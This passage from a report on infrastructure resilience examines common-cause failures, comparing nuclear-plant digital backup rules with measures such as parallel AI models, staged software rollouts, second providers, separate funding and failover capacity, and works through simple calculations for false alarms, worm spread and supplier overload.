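2. For each accident in the plant's safety analysis, the designer assumes that such a failure happens too, and calculates the result with realistic assumptions instead of worst-case ones.
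3. If the failure could disable a safety function, the plant needs a different means of doing the job that the same fault is unlikely to affect. This can be ordinary equipment of good quality.
4. The control room needs displays and manual controls for the most critical functions that do not depend on the digital system.

The third step depends heavily on how much time operators have. Interim NRC guidance in 2007 favored an automatic backup if they would have less than 30 minutes to act. Under later guidance, plants are instead expected to show that their operators can act reliably in the time available. Designers can also avoid adding a backup if the system already has enough internal diversity, or if a device is simple enough that they can test every combination of inputs. In 2023 the commissioners also let plants use risk estimates to justify other solutions. A backup adds expense and can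 also reduce safety by starting equipment when nothing is wrong.

Defenders could ask the same questions about an AI model that several of them share. If the model fails during an attack or an outbreak, a DNA company can hold its orders, so it may not need a second design. A team fighting an intruder, however, needs an automatic backup that works differently, such as fixed rules that cut off a suspicious computer.

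### Six measures and the causes they leave

| Measure | Shared cause it removes | Shared cause it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Several AI models in parallel | Loss of one provider, and blind spots that only one model has | Mistakes that similar training gives to all the models |
| Staged rollout of updates | A faulty update that breaks every machine at once | Faults that appear only after the rollout ends |
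| Offline and manual fallback | Loss of the network, cloud platform or AI provider | Too few staff, and errors in the written instructions |
| Reserved capacity at a second provider | Loss of the main provider | Login services, software or power that both providers use |
| Separate funding lines | A budget dispute that stops several programs | Hiring freezes that cover the whole government |
| Cross-trained reserves of staff | A shortage of general staff in one agency | Crises that each need the whole reserve |

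Models running in parallel can vote, which helped the AI-written programs somewhat, or the system can raise an alarm whenever any one of them does. Suppose two models each miss 20% of attacks and wrongly flag 2% of harmless events, and that both kinds of error have a correlation of 0.4. If an alarm from either model counts, the team misses about 10% of attacks, but false alarms rise from 2% to 3.2% of harmless events. A team that sees 10,000 harmless events a day would get about 120 more false alarms, which can overload the analysts, who are also a shared dependency.

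The models may also share hardware. prue (2025), in *AI in Government*, observes that most advanced AI runs on Nvidia chips, so one flaw in the chips' built-in software could disable models from several companies. The post recommends following the Pentagon, which from the 1960s to the 1980s required two factories to be able to make each critical chip. That policy protected the supply, but two factories making the same design would both reproduce its flaws. Buying chips with different designs, which the post also suggests, would remove more of the shared risk, though less if one manufacturer made them all. Financial Express' *When giants stumble* notes that only a few companies, notably TSMC and Samsung, make the most advanced chips.

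The main decision in a staged rollout is how long each stage should last. An hour would have been enough to catch the fault in CrowdStrike's file. If a supplier divides its customers into four groups and waits a day between them, the last group goes three days without the fix, while attackers can study the patch and exploit the flaw it fixes. A reasonable compromise is to use stages of an hour or two for urgent security fixes and longer ones for changes that can wait.

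If an AI system that sorts 10,000 alerts a day fails, 20 analysts who can each sort 100 by hand can handle only a fifth of them, so staff must decide beforehand which alerts to check first. Information defenses have an easier fallback. Carnegie Endowment (2025) notes that each layer of technology in communication adds a weakness, and a radio announcement needs fewer layers than a social media post. Any fallback must include a way for staff to log in and reach each other, because, as the Financial Express says, backing up the data alone is not enough.

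Reserved capacity at a second provider works only if the two providers are independent. During the Microsoft outage of November 2026, problems spread to AI platforms that rely on Microsoft's infrastructure. Different companies can also make similar mistakes. Tom's Hardware's *The web's infrastructure has a concentration problem* reports that Azure failed less than ten days after AWS in October 2025, and attributes both outages to DNS faults, but Microsoft blamed a mistaken configuration change in a service that routes web traffic. EY, a consulting firm, suggests combining hosted models with ones that organizations run themselves. A model on a defender's own computers keeps working if both providers withdraw theirs, but somebody has to maintain and update it.

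Veterans' hospitals show that separate funding can keep a service open without protecting its staff. Congress funds their medical care a year in advance, so they stayed open during the 43-day shutdown of 2025. But in July of that year, the Department of Veterans Affairs said it expected to lose nearly 30,000 employees by the end of September, through the same hiring freeze and resignations that affected other agencies.

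Reserves of general staff are most useful when their members do not already work for the agencies they would help. In November 2020 Vermont's governor sent a National Guard cyber team to a hospital network hit by ransomware, while other Guard members were helping with the pandemic. The Atlantic Council's *Federal agencies under pressure need smarter systems, not tougher people*, which draws on discussions with national security staff in 2025, describes shifts of 12 to 14 hours and recommends building spare capacity into the agencies themselves.

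### Carnegie's argument for acting early

In their December 2026 report for the Carnegie Endowment, Pendleton and colleagues urge governments and companies to apply proven resilience practices to AI in critical infrastructure now, before it becomes too costly to change course. They compare the situation to the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet. Utilities have struggled with cyberattacks ever since. The Microsoft outage supports acting early, because Microsoft could not quickly reverse a change it had made only months before. A model that had run part of a power grid for years would probably be even harder to remove.

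Past failures give mixed evidence on the warning that AI will leave people fewer chances to step in. Technicians repaired most of the computers that CrowdStrike crashed, and staff reconnected many of the data centers in Virginia by hand. But in Spain, the voltage rose too fast for staff to connect equipment by hand in time. So grid operators need automation for failures that develop in seconds, and people who can take over the recovery.

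No public evidence traces any of the November outages to an AI system running infrastructure. The warning is therefore about where AI use is heading, and better controls on AI would not have prevented the FAA's router failure or the staff losses at CISA.

Pendleton and colleagues also point out that a faulty model at a bank might cause a needless fraud alert, while one at a utility could cut off power. This supports prue's proposal to require the most diversity and testing where a failure would do the most harm.

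### When partial diversity is enough

Whether partial diversity can stop a worm depends on how fast the worm spreads. Suppose that if every computer had the flaw the worm exploits, each infected computer would infect four others before anyone cleaned it. If only a share s of computers have the flaw, each infects 4s others, and the outbreak dies out when s is below 25%. At the 50% limit that Geer and colleagues suggested, the worm would still spread, but it could reach at most half of the machines. Stopping a faster worm requires a much lower share, and the Witty worm spread even though only a tiny share of computers had the flaw it exploited.

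For outages, partial diversity is enough if the part that survives can do the essential work. A hospital with 2,000 computers might need 200 for emergency care. If those 200 used a different security product and did not depend on the hospital's other servers, a faulty update like CrowdStrike's would leave them running. The other 1,800 could still use the common product, so the hospital would keep most of the savings. IDM's *Why cloud service outages ripple across the internet* similarly recommends that organizations stay in the cloud but design their systems to "fail locally".

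### When a failover plan overloads the backup

When one supplier fails, its customers move to the others, which may not have room for them. Suppose N equal suppliers each use a fraction u of their capacity. If one fails and the rest share its work equally, each needs

u × N ÷ (N − 1)

of its capacity. This stays at or below 1 only if u is at most (N − 1) ÷ N, which is 50% for two suppliers, 67% for three and 75% for four. Three suppliers running at 80% cannot absorb the loss of one, because the other two would need 120% of their capacity. Unless they turn away a sixth of the total work, they may fail too. Adding suppliers therefore helps only if the group also keeps enough capacity idle, which is expensive and easy to cut in a quiet year.

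*The Internet Is Decentralised. The Infrastructure We Depend On Is Not* (Komaitis, 2026) reports that the Microsoft outage involved this kind of overload inside one company, after a routine failover changed the flow of traffic. CNA's *Microsoft outage shows that big tech can’t be treated as too big* attributes the outage to a small configuration change instead, and adds that phones and email programs crashed the service again when they all tried to reconnect at once. Reconnecting users in groups would have reduced that surge.

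A backup provider that can't take all the displaced customers also needs to know whom to serve first. PCAST, a council of scientists that advises the US president, recommended setting minimum delivery levels for essential services, and the provider could use such targets to choose. Without an agreed order, it will probably serve whoever connects first, and a video service could take the capacity that a poison-control line needs.
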